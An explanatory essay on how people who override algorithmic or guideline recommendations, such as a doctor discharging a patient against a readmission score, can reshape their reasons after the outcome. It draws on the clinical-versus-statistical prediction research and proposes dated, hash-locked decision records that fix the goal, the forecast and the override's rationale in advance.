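# How reasons for overriding a recommendation get rewritten after the outcome, and how decision records limit it

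## Overrides, rationales and decision records: the basic ideas

Doctors, judges, parole boards and loan officers often get a recommendation for each case from a formula, a guideline or a computer program. Most of them can override it, and when they do, they usually give a reason. Reasons are easy to adjust once the outcome is known. Anyone who later wants to know whether the decision was a good one, or whether people in that job should be able to override recommendations at all, first has to find out what the reason was at the time.

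Suppose a hospital uses a score to estimate a patient's chance of being readmitted within 30 days if they go home today. The hospital's rule advises another night whenever the estimate is above 25%. One woman's estimate is 30%, but her doctor discharges her.

If the patient stays well, the doctor can easily defend the discharge as good judgement, because she was walking steadily that morning and her daughter was staying with her, and the score includes neither fact. If she is readmitted within the week, the doctor can say instead that a 30% risk means seven in ten such patients do not come back, that she badly wanted to be at home, and that another night in hospital has dangers of its own. Both accounts are reasonable, but they describe different decisions. In the first, the doctor was trying to avoid a readmission and had grounds for thinking one unlikely. In the second, the doctor accepted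 the risk the score gave and was trying to get her home. A colleague who hears only one account, after the event, cannot tell whether it was the doctor's reasoning on the day.

The advice to keep her another night is a *recommendation*, which here means any advice from a formula, guideline, alert or AI system about a given case. The discharge is an *override*, a decision by an authorised person to act against the recommendation. The *rationale* is the reason the doctor gives, whether or not it is why the doctor made the decision. A *post-hoc rationale* is one the doctor composes or changes after the decision, often after learning the outcome; it may still be true. The *stated goal* is the result the doctor names in advance as the purpose of the decision, so that someone can check whether it happened. *Private information* is information the doctor has and the formula lacks, such as the sight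 of the patient walking down the corridor.

A doctor who overrides the rule may disagree with the score, thinking the true chance of readmission is nearer 10%, or may accept the 30% and think the risk worth taking for this patient. Outcomes can eventually show whether a doctor's lower estimates are accurate, but they are much less useful for judging whether a risk was worth taking, unless the doctor has said what it was meant to achieve.

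### What counts as a decision record

A *decision record* is a dated entry, made before anyone knows the outcome, that states the decision, its goal, the reasons for it and what the writer expects to happen. For the discharge, it could be two lines long: "Home today against the score's advice, aiming for no readmission within 30 days. Steady on her feet, daughter at home, chance of return about 15%." If she came back, the doctor could still say that the aim had only been to get her home, but the entry would contradict that.

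Hospitals already keep many case notes and coded override reasons, which resemble decision records but aren't the same. An ordinary case note records the patient's condition and the plan for the next clinician. "Stable, home today, clinic in one week" is enough for that purpose, but it includes no goal, no forecast and no sign that the doctor went against a recommendation. A coded override reason is a menu option, such as "not clinically appropriate", that the user must select before continuing in the software. It is quick to enter and easy to count, but the same phrase fits hundreds of patients, so selecting it commits the doctor to very little about the patient being treated.

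An *audit trail* is an automatic log of who wrote, read or changed an entry, and when. It can show that someone rewrote the discharge note on the day the patient came back, but it doesn't ensure that the original note gave a useful reason. A personal decision journal is closest in content to a decision record, since people who keep one often write down what they expect. But the journal is private, so its owner can edit it, lose it or show only the flattering pages without colleagues knowing.

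### Lying, misremembering and never having had a clear reason

A changed story is sometimes, but not always, a lie. A doctor who discharged a patient because the ward needed the bed, but tells her family that she looked strong, is knowingly hiding the real reason.

People can misremember their reasons without being dishonest. The doctor may have noticed the steady walk and thought little of it, then, after a month of good news, recalled it as the deciding reason. In *Statistical Prediction versus Clinical Prediction*, Dawes, Faust and Meehl (1993) ask how many clinical psychologists check their forecasts against clients' lives years later. They also ask whether those who do have kept careful enough records to protect themselves from hindsight bias, the tendency of people who know an outcome to think it was more predictable than it was, and from reconstructing the past to suit the present.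 They pose this as a pointed question, not a finding, but the worry is fair.

The remaining possibility, which gets too little attention, is that the doctor had no clear reason to hide or forget. The doctor may have looked at the patient, formed an overall impression that she was fit to go, and signed the form, thinking of the steady walk and the daughter as reasons only when somebody asked. Grove and Meehl (1996), in *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures*, suspect that this explains many, perhaps most, disagreements between clinicians and formulas. On their account, the clinician has often spotted nothing special and has only weighted the same facts differently, and inconsistently from one case to the next.

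A doctor who misremembers the reason for an override, one who lies about it, and one who never had a clear reason can all give the same explanation afterwards. A record made on the day helps most clearly with misremembering. It also makes lying harder, because the doctor has to choose a story before knowing which one will be useful. A doctor who had no clear reason still has to enter one, and may simply make it up then instead of after the outcome.

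### Why institutions allow overrides at all

The standard argument for letting hospital staff override a score, even if their reasons are this unreliable, comes from the psychologist Paul Meehl, whose 1954 book *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction* began the modern debate. As Grove and Meehl retell his example, a sociologist's equation gives a probability of .84 that a certain professor will go to the movies on a certain Friday. No sensible person would keep that estimate after learning, as the sociologist then does, that the professor broke a leg a few days ago and is immobilised in a hip cast.

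The equation has no term for hip casts because they are too rare to be worth including, but the omission still matters when someone has one. Although each such fact is rare, there are many different ones, so together they may affect a fair number of people. A formula built from common facts will always leave some of these out, and a person on the spot can see them.

Grove and Meehl are careful about how far the example applies. It works because both the cast and its effect are nearly certain. Anyone can verify the cast by looking, and everyone agrees on how a hip cast affects a person's plans for the evening. A parole board's sense that a prisoner has "turned a corner" lacks both kinds of certainty. The steady walk and the daughter at home fall somewhere between, because both are easy to verify but how much either lowers the chance of readmission is far from obvious.

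Another ground for discretion is that doctors and trial judges often weigh benefits that the formula's measure of success leaves out, as Recht (2025) points out in *The Actuary's Final Word on Algorithmic Decision Making*. He adds that formulas become less accurate as populations change, and that medical risk scores may stay in use unchanged for decades although they lose their accuracy within years.

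### How people and formulas compare

The case for overriding depends on people recognising real broken-leg cases without seeing them where there are none. A long series of studies casts doubt on overrides. These studies compare clinical prediction, in which a person thinks over the facts and judges what will happen, with statistical or mechanical prediction, in which a fixed procedure combines the facts into a forecast.

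The procedure can be very crude. In a 1928 report on parole in Illinois, the sociologist Ernest Burgess listed 21 facts about each prisoner, such as the type of offence and whether the man had ever held a job, and counted the favourable ones. Recht reports that one of the 68 men with at least 16 favourable facts offended again, as did 19 of the 25 men with fewer than five. By 1954 Meehl had found between 16 and 20 comparisons of people with formulas, depending on how strictly one judged relevance. Pollock's *Notes on Meehl 1954 Clinical versus Statistical Prediction* reproduces the passage in which Meehl reported that the formula was about as good or better in all but one.

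The largest count, *Clinical versus mechanical prediction* (Grove, Zald and colleagues, 2000), covers 136 studies of health and human behaviour. It counted a difference only if it was at least roughly as large as the gap between being right 50% of the time and 60%. The formula was more accurate by that margin in 63 studies (46%), the clinicians were in 8 (6%), and the two were about even in 65 (48%). On average, the mechanical forecasts were about 10% more accurate. A 2006 meta-analysis by Stefanía Ægisdóttir and colleagues found much the same. Recht's summary of its 48 comparisons reports that 52% favoured the statistical method, 10% favoured clinical judgement and 38% showed similar performance.

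These figures are worse for the clinicians than they look. In most of the 136 studies, the clinicians had all the information the formula used and more, so they already had some private information. Grove and Meehl, describing the same studies, could find nothing that the eight exceptions had in common and little sign that training or experience helped.

A formula can predict better than people do and still predict poorly. Dawes and colleagues describe a study of 743 Pennsylvania parole decisions in which none of the parole interviewers' ratings correlated above .06 with any outcome. A model using three background facts had a correlation of .22.

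Some exceptions also seem to reflect real private information. Dawes and colleagues cite a study of critically ill patients in which a specialist who had examined them predicted their outcomes better than a standard severity score did. They suspect that the specialist saw things at the bedside that the score left out. They would prefer to add such things to the formula, and they note that a later version of the same score outperformed doctors' judgement.

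### What the comparisons leave untested

Grove and Meehl argue from these results that clinicians' departures from the formula tend to be mistakes. Suppose a clinician and a formula each make yes-or-no forecasts for 1,000 patients and agree on 800. They are right equally often on those 800. On each of the other 200, exactly one of them is right, so the clinician is more accurate overall only if he or she is right in more than 100. In general, if they disagree on a share *d* of cases and the clinician is right in a share *r* of the disagreements, the clinician's hit rate exceeds the formula's by *d*(2*r* − 1). Clinicians are not more accurate than the formula in the studies, which implies that they are not right in most of the disagreements.

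The arithmetic is correct, but it supports less than that for the studies that ended about even. With disagreement on a fifth of cases, an overall gap of under ten points either way is compatible with the clinician being right in a quarter to three quarters of the disagreements, so a tie overall is little evidence of who was right when they disagreed.

Grove and Meehl themselves raise a more serious difficulty. Some disagreements are deliberate, because the clinician has seen what looks like a broken leg, and the rest come from inconsistent weighing. Suppose (the numbers are invented) that 40 of the 200 disagreements are deliberate and the clinician is right in 32 of them, but in only 56 of the other 160. The clinician is then right in 88 cases overall and the formula in 112, so the clinician appears to do worse by overriding the formula, even though 80% of the deliberate overrides were right.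 Forbidding only the deliberate overrides would reduce the number of correct forecasts by another 24.

The comparisons cannot separate the two kinds because they were not designed to. Typically the clinician forecasts every case, and the researchers then compare those forecasts with the formula's. The doctor in the discharge case, by contrast, sees the 30%, follows the score on most days and departs from it on this one. Grove and Meehl left out comparisons in which clinicians could decline to predict the hard cases while the formula had to predict them all. This was right for a fair comparison, but it removed studies in which people chose where to use their judgement.

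A few experiments come closer by showing people the formula's answer and letting them try to improve on it. According to Dawes and colleagues, people did worse than the formula alone in the few settings tried. In one, participants had to pick the winners of a baseball award, knowing that the candidate whose team finished higher had won 70% of the time. Always following that rule would have produced 14 correct answers, and both experts and non-experts averaged fewer. The experts did worse than the non-experts, apparently because they used the rule less, even though they were more likely to remember who had won.

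In an older study, which Pollock quotes from Meehl's book, 14 counsellors forecast the grades of 543 first-year students. Counsellors who knew the formula's prediction tended to be less accurate than the formula, though the result was borderline statistically significant. Seeing the prediction also brought the weaker counsellors up to the level of the good ones.

These results are evidence against casual changes to a recommendation, but weaker evidence about professionals who override it rarely and for a reason they could name. In 1996 Grove and Meehl called whether such overrides help a very important question, and they knew of no study that addressed it. Meehl had told clinicians who felt surer about a particular case to count how often they were right when they felt that way. If deliberate overrides did turn out to help, he and Grove wanted clinicians to set a high threshold and act only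 on clear-cut facts. The doctor could accept that advice and still send the patient home, because the patient's steady walk and a daughter in the house seem clear-cut to the doctor who noticed them.

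## Theory: why a single override can be defended whatever happens

When the doctor discharged the patient against the score's recommendation, the doctor had an aim, had noticed certain things about her and was willing to accept a certain risk. Unless the doctor wrote these down, nobody else can establish them later. Nobody can know what would have happened if the patient had stayed another night, either. Each of these unknowns makes it possible to defend the discharge sensibly, however the case turns out.

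| What nobody wrote down | Defence if she stays well | Defence if she is back within the week |
|---|---|---|
| The goal | The aim was to avoid a readmission, and there was none. | The aim was to get her home, where she wanted to be, and she had four good days there. |
| The private information | She walked steadily, and the score takes no account of that. | She looked well when she left. Whatever brought her back started later. |
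| The risk accepted | Her real chance of coming back was nearer 10% than 30%. | The score was right at 30%, and the risk was worth taking. |
| What would have happened otherwise | Another night would have exposed her to infection for nothing. | She would have come back even after another night. |

Each row of the table has one answer for when the patient comes back and another for when the patient doesn't. Only one of these can happen, so the doctor never has to give both answers, which may contradict each other. The doctor also needs only one row at a time, and if a colleague doubts that a steady walk means much, the doctor can cite the patient's wish to be at home instead.

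### How little an acceptable story proves

An override is sound if it was a good decision given what the doctor knew on the day. A colleague who hears an acceptable story about an override should multiply their earlier odds that it was sound by the likelihood ratio. This ratio is the probability that a sound override comes with such a story, divided by the probability that an unsound one does.

Suppose doctors can tell an acceptable story about 95% of their sound overrides and 90% of their unsound ones. These figures are invented, but the table suggests that the figure for unsound overrides can't be much lower than the figure for sound ones. The ratio is 95/90, or about 1.06, so a colleague who began at even odds would be only about 51% confident that the override was sound after hearing an acceptable story.

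Now suppose the doctor states a test in advance, and that 80% of sound overrides and 40% of unsound ones would pass it. The ratio for a pass is 2, which raises the colleague's confidence that the override was sound from 50% to 67%. A failure changes that confidence more, lowering it from 50% to 25%, because 20% of sound overrides and 60% of unsound ones would fail.

Hearing more stories helps the colleague only slowly. Suppose a doctor's overrides are either all sound or all unsound. Even if each story were independent evidence, it would take 13 acceptable stories in a row to shift the colleague's opinion as much as a single passed test. The stories wouldn't be independent, because a doctor who is good at explaining things is good at it every time.

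A ratio of 2 is high for one discharge, though. Suppose the doctor writes down a 15% chance of readmission, the score gives 30%, and one of them is right. The patient then stays well 85% of the time if the doctor is right and 70% of the time if the score is. If she stays well, the ratio is only 1.21, which brings the colleague's confidence that the doctor was right to 55%, so a written forecast for one patient is not much better evidence than a story. For a single case to provide stronger evidence, the doctor would have to write down more predictions that could turn out wrong, such as that the daughter will stay all week or that the patient will manage the stairs.

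Repeated forecasts are far more useful than a single one. If the doctor writes 15% for each of 50 such patients and 7 of them come back, the colleague moves from 50% to 97% in the doctor's favour.

### Meehl's demand for a count

Meehl makes the same point without arithmetic. He advises counting how often clinicians are right when they claim that a case is different. The last paragraph of his 1954 book, which Recht quotes, ends with "Always the actuary will have the final word." In it, Meehl advises ignoring clinicians who are right less often than the table even in these cases.

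The count has to include every occasion on which the clinician made the claim, and memory is a poor record of these. Grove and Meehl observe that clinicians dwell on the cases in which they could have corrected the formula's mistake and overlook those in which they would have overruled a correct prediction. They quote the nineteenth-century economist William Stanley Jevons: "men mark where they hit, and not where they miss." Clinicians have to record the claim before the outcome is known, because if they note it only once it has come true, the misses are never counted.

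A short count of overrides can also make someone who is merely lucky look skilled. In a passage that Pollock reproduces, Meehl calls for studies that follow clinicians over time, to separate those who are reliably good from "the momentarily luckiest fellow" in a mediocre group. If 20 doctors each override ten times, and each override has a 50% chance of being right, there is about a two-in-three chance that at least one doctor will be right eight times or more. A reviewer searching for experts would pick out that doctor.

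Some clinicians reject counting altogether because they consider every patient unique. The psychologist Gordon Allport defended this view in 1942, in a passage that Recht quotes. Even if 80% of delinquents from broken homes offend again, Allport argued, it doesn't follow that a particular one has an 80% chance of doing so, because he is certain either to reoffend or not, for causes in his own life. Grove and Meehl reply with the example of a prisoner who must play Russian roulette but can choose between two six-chamber revolvers, one with a single live round and the other with five. He will play only once and will certainly either live or die, but nobody in his position would say that the choice of revolver doesn't matter.

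This answers Allport, but it leaves a difficulty that Grove and Meehl accept. Unlike a revolver, where the six chambers are all there is to consider, a patient belongs to many groups at once, each with its own rate. Their example is Meehl's own chance of dying within the year. The estimate starts at the rate for white men of 75, rises because of his damaged heart valve, falls because he is slim, has given up smoking and walks five miles a day, and rises again because of his thickened heart muscle. Each figure is correct for the group it describes, and ten yes-or-no facts are enough to define 1,024 such groups.

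The usual advice, which they trace to the philosopher Hans Reichenbach, is to use the narrowest group that still has enough cases to give a stable rate. They find this unsatisfactory as it stands, because stability is a matter of degree. A doctor who overrides a recommendation can therefore also wait for the outcome before choosing which group to compare the patient with. If she stays well, the doctor can group her with the steady walkers who have family at home, and if she comes back, with the frail 80-year-olds, for whom nobody could have expected better. Writing down on the day which facts set her apart fixes the group before the outcome is known.

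### Choosing the score chooses the winner

Recht goes further than Meehl, arguing that once everyone agrees to judge forecasts by their average score, the statistical method has more or less won before anyone collects a result. In his proof, each patient has recorded data, *x*, and an outcome, *y*, which is 1 if she is readmitted and 0 if she isn't. A forecaster gives each patient a number *p*, and a scoring rule *S*(*p*, *y*), fixed beforehand, turns the forecast and the outcome into a penalty. Patients with identical data must get identical forecasts, because the forecaster has no other information.

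Now sort the patients into groups with the same data, and let *q* be the share of a group that comes back. The average penalty for the group is

*q* · *S*(*p*, 1) + (1 − *q*) · *S*(*p*, 0).

The overall average is the average of these group averages, weighted by group size, so the forecaster does best by choosing the *p* that minimizes this expression for each group. That choice depends only on the group's rate and the scoring rule, not on anything about an individual patient.

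Recht's example is the Brier score, the squared gap between the stated probability and what happened, averaged over cases. Lower scores are better, and the best forecast is exactly *q*. If 30 of 100 patients come back, a forecast of 30% for each scores 0.21, while a forecast of 10% for each scores 0.25. He calls the general result *metrical determinism*, meaning that the choice of measure determines the best procedure.

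The proof is correct, but its conclusion depends heavily on its conditions. Only someone who had already seen all the outcomes could compute the best forecast. A real formula has to use rates from past patients, who may differ from the new ones. The proof also assumes that the doctor and the formula have the same data. Suppose instead that the doctor can see who walks steadily, but the formula doesn't include that information. If 50 of the 100 patients walk steadily, and 5 of them come back, compared with 25 of the other 50, a doctor who forecasts 10% for the steady walkers and 50% for the rest scores 0.17 and beats the formula. Such private information would show up in Meehl's count.

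Setting the scoring rule beforehand is more important for overrides. In an invented example, 100 patients each have an estimated 30% risk of readmission, which another night in hospital would lower to 20%. The hospital's rule is to keep them all, but the doctors would send them all home. Each readmission takes up a bed for four days.

| | Keep all 100 another night | Send all 100 home today |
|---|---|---|
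| Readmissions | 20 | 30 |
| Bed-days for the extra night | 100 | 0 |
| Bed-days for the readmissions | 80 | 120 |
| Total bed-days | 180 | 120 |

The rule does better on readmissions, and the doctors do better on bed-days. If readmitted patients stayed for 12 days instead of four, the rule would do better on both, with 340 bed-days to the doctors' 360. A manager who sees the figures before deciding what the ward's goal was can therefore choose which side did better without changing any numbers. Recht's argument usually supports formulas, but it is an equally good reason to write down the goal before seeing the results.

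### Goals the score leaves out, and outcomes nobody sees

The person deciding often has an *omitted goal*, an aim that the formula's score doesn't measure. A bail algorithm may predict only whether a defendant will fail to appear in court, while the judge also cares about violence, or about what jail would do to a 19-year-old. A judge may agree with the algorithm's prediction that a man will appear, but still detain him to prevent violence. Scoring that decision by court appearances wouldn't test the judge's reason for it.

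However, the goals an algorithm omits may not be legitimate. A judge who is harsher on black defendants also has a goal that the algorithm doesn't measure, and that goal would explain the judge's overrides just as well. Finding a goal that fits a decision therefore explains the decision but doesn't show that it was justified.

The other difficulty is *selective observation*, also called the selective labels problem. The decision determines which outcomes anyone sees. In bail cases, as *The Selective Labels Problem* explains, a defendant can miss a court date only if the judge has released him, so the cases with known outcomes are not a random sample of all cases. The same problem arises when an employer turns down an applicant or a doctor decides against testing for a heart attack. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) gives the example of doctors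 who decide whether to extend life support for comatose patients by predicting whether they will recover. If the doctors stop life support because they expect no recovery, the patient's death seems to confirm their prediction.

This makes some overrides much safer than others for the person making them. A judge can be proved wrong within weeks for releasing someone against advice, but never for detaining someone against advice. A reviewer who counts only visible mistakes will therefore find them only among the lenient overrides.

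Suppose a judge hears 100 cases and releases 70 defendants, of whom 14 fail to appear. Any number of the 30 in jail, from none to all, could have failed to appear if released. The judge can always say that all 30 would have, and that something in their manner, which wasn't in the file, showed it. The judge may be right. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) starts from this uncertainty, since an override may add valuable private information or bring back human bias and error.

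Rambachan (2022), in *Identifying Prediction Mistakes in Observational Data*, asks whether a judge's decisions to release or detain defendants could all have come from someone with consistent aims, accurate beliefs and information the researcher lacked. He proves that, within a broad class of possible aims, such a person could always have made these decisions if the unobserved outcomes may take any value. The same is true if the judge's aims may vary with every recorded characteristic of the defendant, so long as the detained defendants could have been at least as risky as the released ones. This holds for a judge's entire caseload, so any single override can be defended in the same way.

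Rambachan also works out when a mistake can be proved. For example, a judge might release some people who have missed court dates before, and 40% of them fail to appear. The judge also detains some people with clean records, and there is good evidence that at most 25% of them would have failed to appear. If the judge's aims treat the two groups alike, the judge has made a mistake. Releasing more people with clean records and fewer of the others would have been better, whatever the judge had seen in the courtroom. The judge can dispute this only by claiming different aims for the two groups or by rejecting the 25% figure. So someone has to decide in advance which characteristics may affect the aim. Rambachan suggests basing that decision on established research practice, or on legal or social norms about what ought to count. He also suggests that researchers report how their conclusions change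 under other assumptions.

A limit such as the 25% has to come from other evidence, such as a comparison between judges. Suppose a more lenient colleague hears 100 similar cases, assigned more or less at random, releases 90 defendants and sees 18 fail to appear. If the court released everyone, then between 18 and 28 in every 100 would fail to appear. Since 14 of the 70 defendants released by the first judge failed to appear, between 4 and 14 of the 30 that judge detained would have done the same. The claim that all 30 would have fled is no longer believable, although nobody can say which of them would have.

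Writing down the goal helps with only one of these two problems, because it doesn't show what another night in hospital would have done. The doctor can also record what they expected from another night, but checking whether they were right requires data on comparable patients who stayed.

### Aims and skills that are hard to write down

Defenders of discretion can accept all of this and still think it misses what professionals are for. Recht is one of them, even though he proved that the formula wins on average. He thinks the comparison unfairly favors the formula because it admits only questions that people have already put into a form machines can answer. He also argues that people affected by a decision care more about its effect on them than about its effect on the average. Meehl himself claimed less than his reputation suggests. By Recht's account, he confined his argument to questions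 with a short list of possible answers and thought clinical expertise indispensable for open-ended ones.

A decision record can include an unmeasured aim, provided the doctor can name it. The entry might read, "Home today. She wants to be there for her husband's birthday on Sunday, and we both accept the 30%." Anyone can check whether she was at home on Sunday. Whether the birthday was worth the risk is a matter of judgement that counting readmissions can't settle. But a colleague who thinks it wasn't can tell the doctor that afternoon, before either of them knows the outcome.

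It is less obvious what to do about skill that people can't put into words. The philosopher Michael Polanyi argued in the 1960s that we know more than we can tell. His standard example was that we can pick a familiar face out of a huge crowd without being able to say how. The psychologist Gary Klein similarly found that experienced firefighters often recognised what to do without comparing options. If the doctor's sense that the patient is fit to leave comes from this kind of skill, "steady on her feet" may express it poorly, and a reviewer who later finds that reason weak may conclude that the judgement was weak too.

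Meehl replied that even if a clinician can't explain how he arrived at a guess, once it is definite enough "we can check up on him actuarially." The doctor can write "about 10%, can't say why" and build up a track record like anyone else's. This seems right to the extent that the skill produces better predictions, and it suggests that a good record should require a forecast but accept "none I can name" as the reason.

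Impressions can also go into a formula. Grove and Meehl describe a scale from 1941 for predicting how 343 patients with schizophrenia would respond to electroshock therapy. It combined 30 ratings from the patients' histories and psychiatric examinations, some highly impressionistic, such as whether a patient had an "oral" or an "anal" character. The scale correctly predicted the outcome for 90% of the patients who went into remission and 85% of those who didn't improve, compared with 52% and 49% for the psychiatric staff's overall verdict. The staff's impressions contained useful information, but a simple weighted sum made better use of it than the staff did.

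Some kinds of skill can't be recorded as a forecast. A doctor may be good at noticing that the real problem is a patient's fear of going home, or at changing the plan when the patient mentions on the way out that her daughter leaves on Thursday. The doctor has no probability to write down beforehand, because the skill lies in seeing which question to ask. A record made earlier that day would miss this skill, and a rule that held the doctor to the earlier goal would do harm. Adding a second dated entry when the aim changes, before the result is known, partly solves this problem.

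Records also have drawbacks. Recht, citing Klein, warns that too many mechanical rules erode expertise, exhaust people with demands from computer systems and make them complacent. Requiring an entry for every override adds another such rule. A doctor who has to write one 20 times a day will soon use a stock sentence, which is no harder to defend after the outcome than a reason made up at that point.

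## What a decision record has to fix

After the outcome is known, a doctor can revise their account of the goal of a discharge, the facts that set the patient apart, the risk accepted and the other choices available. A useful record needs a line for each of these, written on the day of the decision.

The record also needs the recommendation, copied as it appeared on the screen, because running the score again later may use different data. Ötles, Oh and colleagues (2021), in *Mind the Performance Gap*, tested a model that estimates each inpatient's risk of *Clostridioides difficile*, a bowel infection. Its Brier score was worse when it ran live on 26,864 hospital stays (0.189) than on stored records from the year before (0.163). They traced most of the gap to differences in the data rather than to changes in patients or care. For example, staff may back-date vital signs, and new data typically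 took between a day and a week to reach the research database. If someone recomputed the discharged woman's score from the completed chart and got 22% instead of 30%, she would fall below the hospital's 25% threshold, and the doctor would appear not to have overridden the recommendation.

The entry then gives the decision and the name of the person who made it. *Who Can Say No?* (2026), a proposal about the release of advanced AI systems, would require a record, written before anyone acts on a decision, that names whoever overrode a warning. The record would also include what any challengers said, but withhold their names from the public so that junior staff could object without penalty. On a ward, the doctor could note that the nurse would have kept the patient.

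### Goals, facts and forecasts

The doctor has to write down the main goal and any goal that competes with it. A night in hospital has its own dangers. Hauck and Zhao's *How dangerous is a day in hospital?* (2011) found, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Longer hospital stays increase chances of infection*, that each extra night raised a patient's chance of infection by 1.6%, of an adverse drug reaction by 0.5% and of a pressure ulcer by 0.5%. A doctor who wrote only "avoid readmission" could later cite these figures as a new justification. Writing down how much of one goal the doctor would give up for the other helps most. "At 30% I would keep her" shows that the doctor disputes the score and isn't just accepting the risk.

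The next line is for information the formula lacked, so the doctor has to know what the formula includes. *Clinicians can independently predict 30-day hospital readmissions* (Miller, Nguyen and colleagues, 2018) lists the four inputs of the LACE index, a widely used readmission score: length of stay, acuity of admission, other illnesses and emergency visits in the past six months. A doctor using that score could enter a patient's steady walk on this line, but not a second emergency visit in January, because the score already includes it.

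Many overrides don't involve private information. In *Learning from Disagreement*, Singh, Gupta and colleagues (2026) list four other sources: a different judgement of the same facts, a shortage of time or staff, a local protocol, and a clinician's lack of skill or confidence to follow the advice. They give the example of a nurse practitioner who knows that guidelines recommend a heart-failure drug but has never started a patient on it, so refers the patient to a cardiologist. Their proposed record stores the patient's condition, the recommendation, the response and the later outcome, but no stated reason. They would infer the reason from patterns across many overrides. That may work for improving the software, but it can't establish why a clinician overrode a particular recommendation. A written reason could, although few people will admit in writing that they lack experience.

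Impressions need to be recorded before the outcome is known, because knowing it can change them. *The HEART score in predicting major adverse cardiac events*, a plan for a review of a chest-pain score, warns that assessors working from old records may be more inclined to rate a patient's history as "highly suspicious" if they know that the patient went on to have a serious cardiac event.

The rejected alternatives matter because a decision looks better next to a bad option. If the doctor doesn't record them, someone can later compare the discharge with whichever alternative would have gone worst.

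The forecast should give the probability of a named outcome by a named date. "Low risk" could mean 5% or 25%, and it could refer to this week or this year. The outcome also has to be something that somebody will see. Miller and colleagues couldn't detect readmissions to hospitals outside their own group, so checking a forecast about readmission to any hospital may require a phone call.

Finally, the doctor writes down what would show that the decision was wrong. *Accountable AI with Grounded, Faithful, Consistent, Actionable Rationales* (2026), which describes a program for matching patients to clinical trials, similarly requires the decision-maker to state the assumptions behind a decision and its "pivotal conditions", the facts that would reverse it if they changed. For the discharge, one such fact is that the daughter is staying. These conditions cover what would have changed the doctor's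 mind on the day. The doctor also has to say which later events would count against the decision, because otherwise the doctor could explain any readmission as bad luck.

### A full entry and a weak one

| Field | Full entry | Weak entry |
|---|---|---|
| Recommendation as shown | 3 March, 10:40. Score 30%. Rule: keep if above 25%. | Score overridden. |
| Decision | Home today. Dr Lewis. Ward nurse would have kept her. | Discharged. |
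| Main goal | No unplanned readmission within 30 days. | Benefits outweigh risks. |
| Goal traded against it | She wants to be home, and a night here risks infection. Worth a few points of readmission risk, no more. At 30% I would keep her. | |
| Information the score lacks | Walked the corridor and a flight of stairs unaided this morning. Daughter staying until 10 March. | Clinical judgment. |
| Alternatives rejected | Another night: nothing left to treat or watch for. Home with nurse visits: none free before Friday. | |
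| Forecast | 15% chance of an unplanned admission to any hospital by 2 April. | |
| What would count as wrong | An unplanned admission for any cause. Also a fall this week, or the daughter leaving early. | |

Suppose the woman comes back on 20 March with a chest infection. After writing the full entry, Dr Lewis can't say that the aim was only to get her home, or that a 30% risk was worth taking. Dr Lewis also can't dismiss the infection because it started after she left, since the entry counts an admission for any cause. If the woman stays well instead, Dr Lewis can't claim to have been certain, or credit a reassuring sign that nobody mentioned on 3 March.

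The full entry also protects the doctor. After the readmission, a manager can't say that Dr Lewis overlooked the score or never considered keeping the patient another night.

Dr Lewis still has two defences. The first is that a 15% chance sometimes comes up, which is true and can be tested only with a group of forecasts. The second is that the patient would have come back even after another night. The line about having nothing left to watch for limits the second defence a little, because that line would look bad if the patient had developed a fever that same evening.

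The weak entry is compatible with every one of these stories.

### Locking the entry

None of this helps if the doctor can rewrite the entry in April. Before computers, inventors had much the same problem when they needed to prove the date of an idea. *How to Time-Stamp a Digital Document* (Haber and Stornetta, 1991) describes the usual solution, a notebook with numbered, sewn-in pages and none left blank. A notary or manager stamps it at intervals. Tampering with the notebook tends to leave visible traces, but anyone can change a digital file without leaving any.

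In the simplest digital equivalent, the computer rather than the doctor adds the date and time, and the storage is append-only, so people can add entries but can't alter or delete them. eCFR's *Controls for closed systems*, the online text of a US rule on electronic records, requires a time-stamped audit trail and forbids changes that obscure earlier information. Gabriel Buta, writing on the blog of the pharmaceutical engineering society ISPE, complains that many teams reduce the requirement to logging who changed what and when.

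Locking a record shouldn't prevent honest corrections. CMS, the agency that runs Medicare, sets out a workable method in *Update for Amendments, Corrections and Delayed Entries in Medical Documentation* (2012). The writer labels, dates and signs the change, and leaves the original readable. On paper, this usually means a single line through the old words. Suppose the daughter phones on 4 March to say she has to leave the next day. Dr Lewis adds a dated line that raises the forecast to 25% and asks for a nurse visit. The original 15% stays, and a reviewer still judges the discharge by that figure.

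A hospital that controls its own storage could still alter an entry, perhaps because a family is suing. A *cryptographic hash* makes such a change detectable. A program converts the whole entry into a short, fixed-length string of characters. The same entry always produces the same string, but changing "15%" to "25%" produces a different one, and nobody has a practical way to write another entry that produces the original string. *Cryptographic hash function*, a glossary page from the US standards agency NIST, includes a definition that compares the string to a fingerprint of the file. The hospital can give the string to an outsider without disclosing anything about the patient. Anyone who later doubts the entry can rerun the program and compare the strings.

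The outsider might also put a false date on the string. Haber and Stornetta's solution was to link the stamps. Each certificate includes part of the one before it, so a forger inserting an entry would also have to fake the certificates that follow, and other customers already hold copies of those. The company Surety has used these ideas since 1995. Decentralized Thoughts' *The first blockchain or how to time stamp a digital document* (2020) includes photographs of Haber in 2018 with the current hash printed in the *New York Times*. Nobody could alter the hash in every copy of the newspaper.

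Stamping each entry separately would be expensive, so Haber and Stornetta suggest hashing every document into a daily log and stamping only the log. The stamped log also shows whether anyone has destroyed an entry. The method suits overrides particularly well because nobody knows on 3 March which discharges will go badly, and by the time someone has a motive to change an entry, that day's log has already been stamped.

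Locking an entry doesn't ensure that it is sincere or complete. If Dr Lewis discharged the woman because the ward needed her bed but wrote "steady on her feet", the hash preserves the false reason. The doctor may also leave out a worrying blood test. A doctor could also lock two private notes, one predicting a readmission and one predicting none, and later show only the one that turned out right. A shared log of all entries prevents this.

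A time stamp proves only that the text existed by a certain time, so a reviewer has to compare it with the time of the outcome. Miller and colleagues accepted forecasts up to 48 hours after discharge but excluded patients who had already come back.

*Governed Reasoning for Institutional AI* (Seck, 2026) proposes that AI systems handling matters such as insurance appeals should log each step in a chain of hashes as they work. Seck argues that an explanation should record reasoning as it occurred, not summarize it afterwards. Doctors have no such log of their thinking. Their notes are summaries from the start, and locking a note only prevents them from replacing it with another summary.

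### Reviewing the reasoning before opening the outcome

Reviewers who know how a case ended tend to judge the decision by its outcome. In *Does Knowledge of Clinical Case Outcome Influence Supervisor Evaluation*, 62 supervisors of trainee GPs marked diagnostic decisions out of ten. The case descriptions differed only in a final sentence giving the outcome, yet the average mark was 6.26 when the patient did well and 5.25 when the patient did badly.

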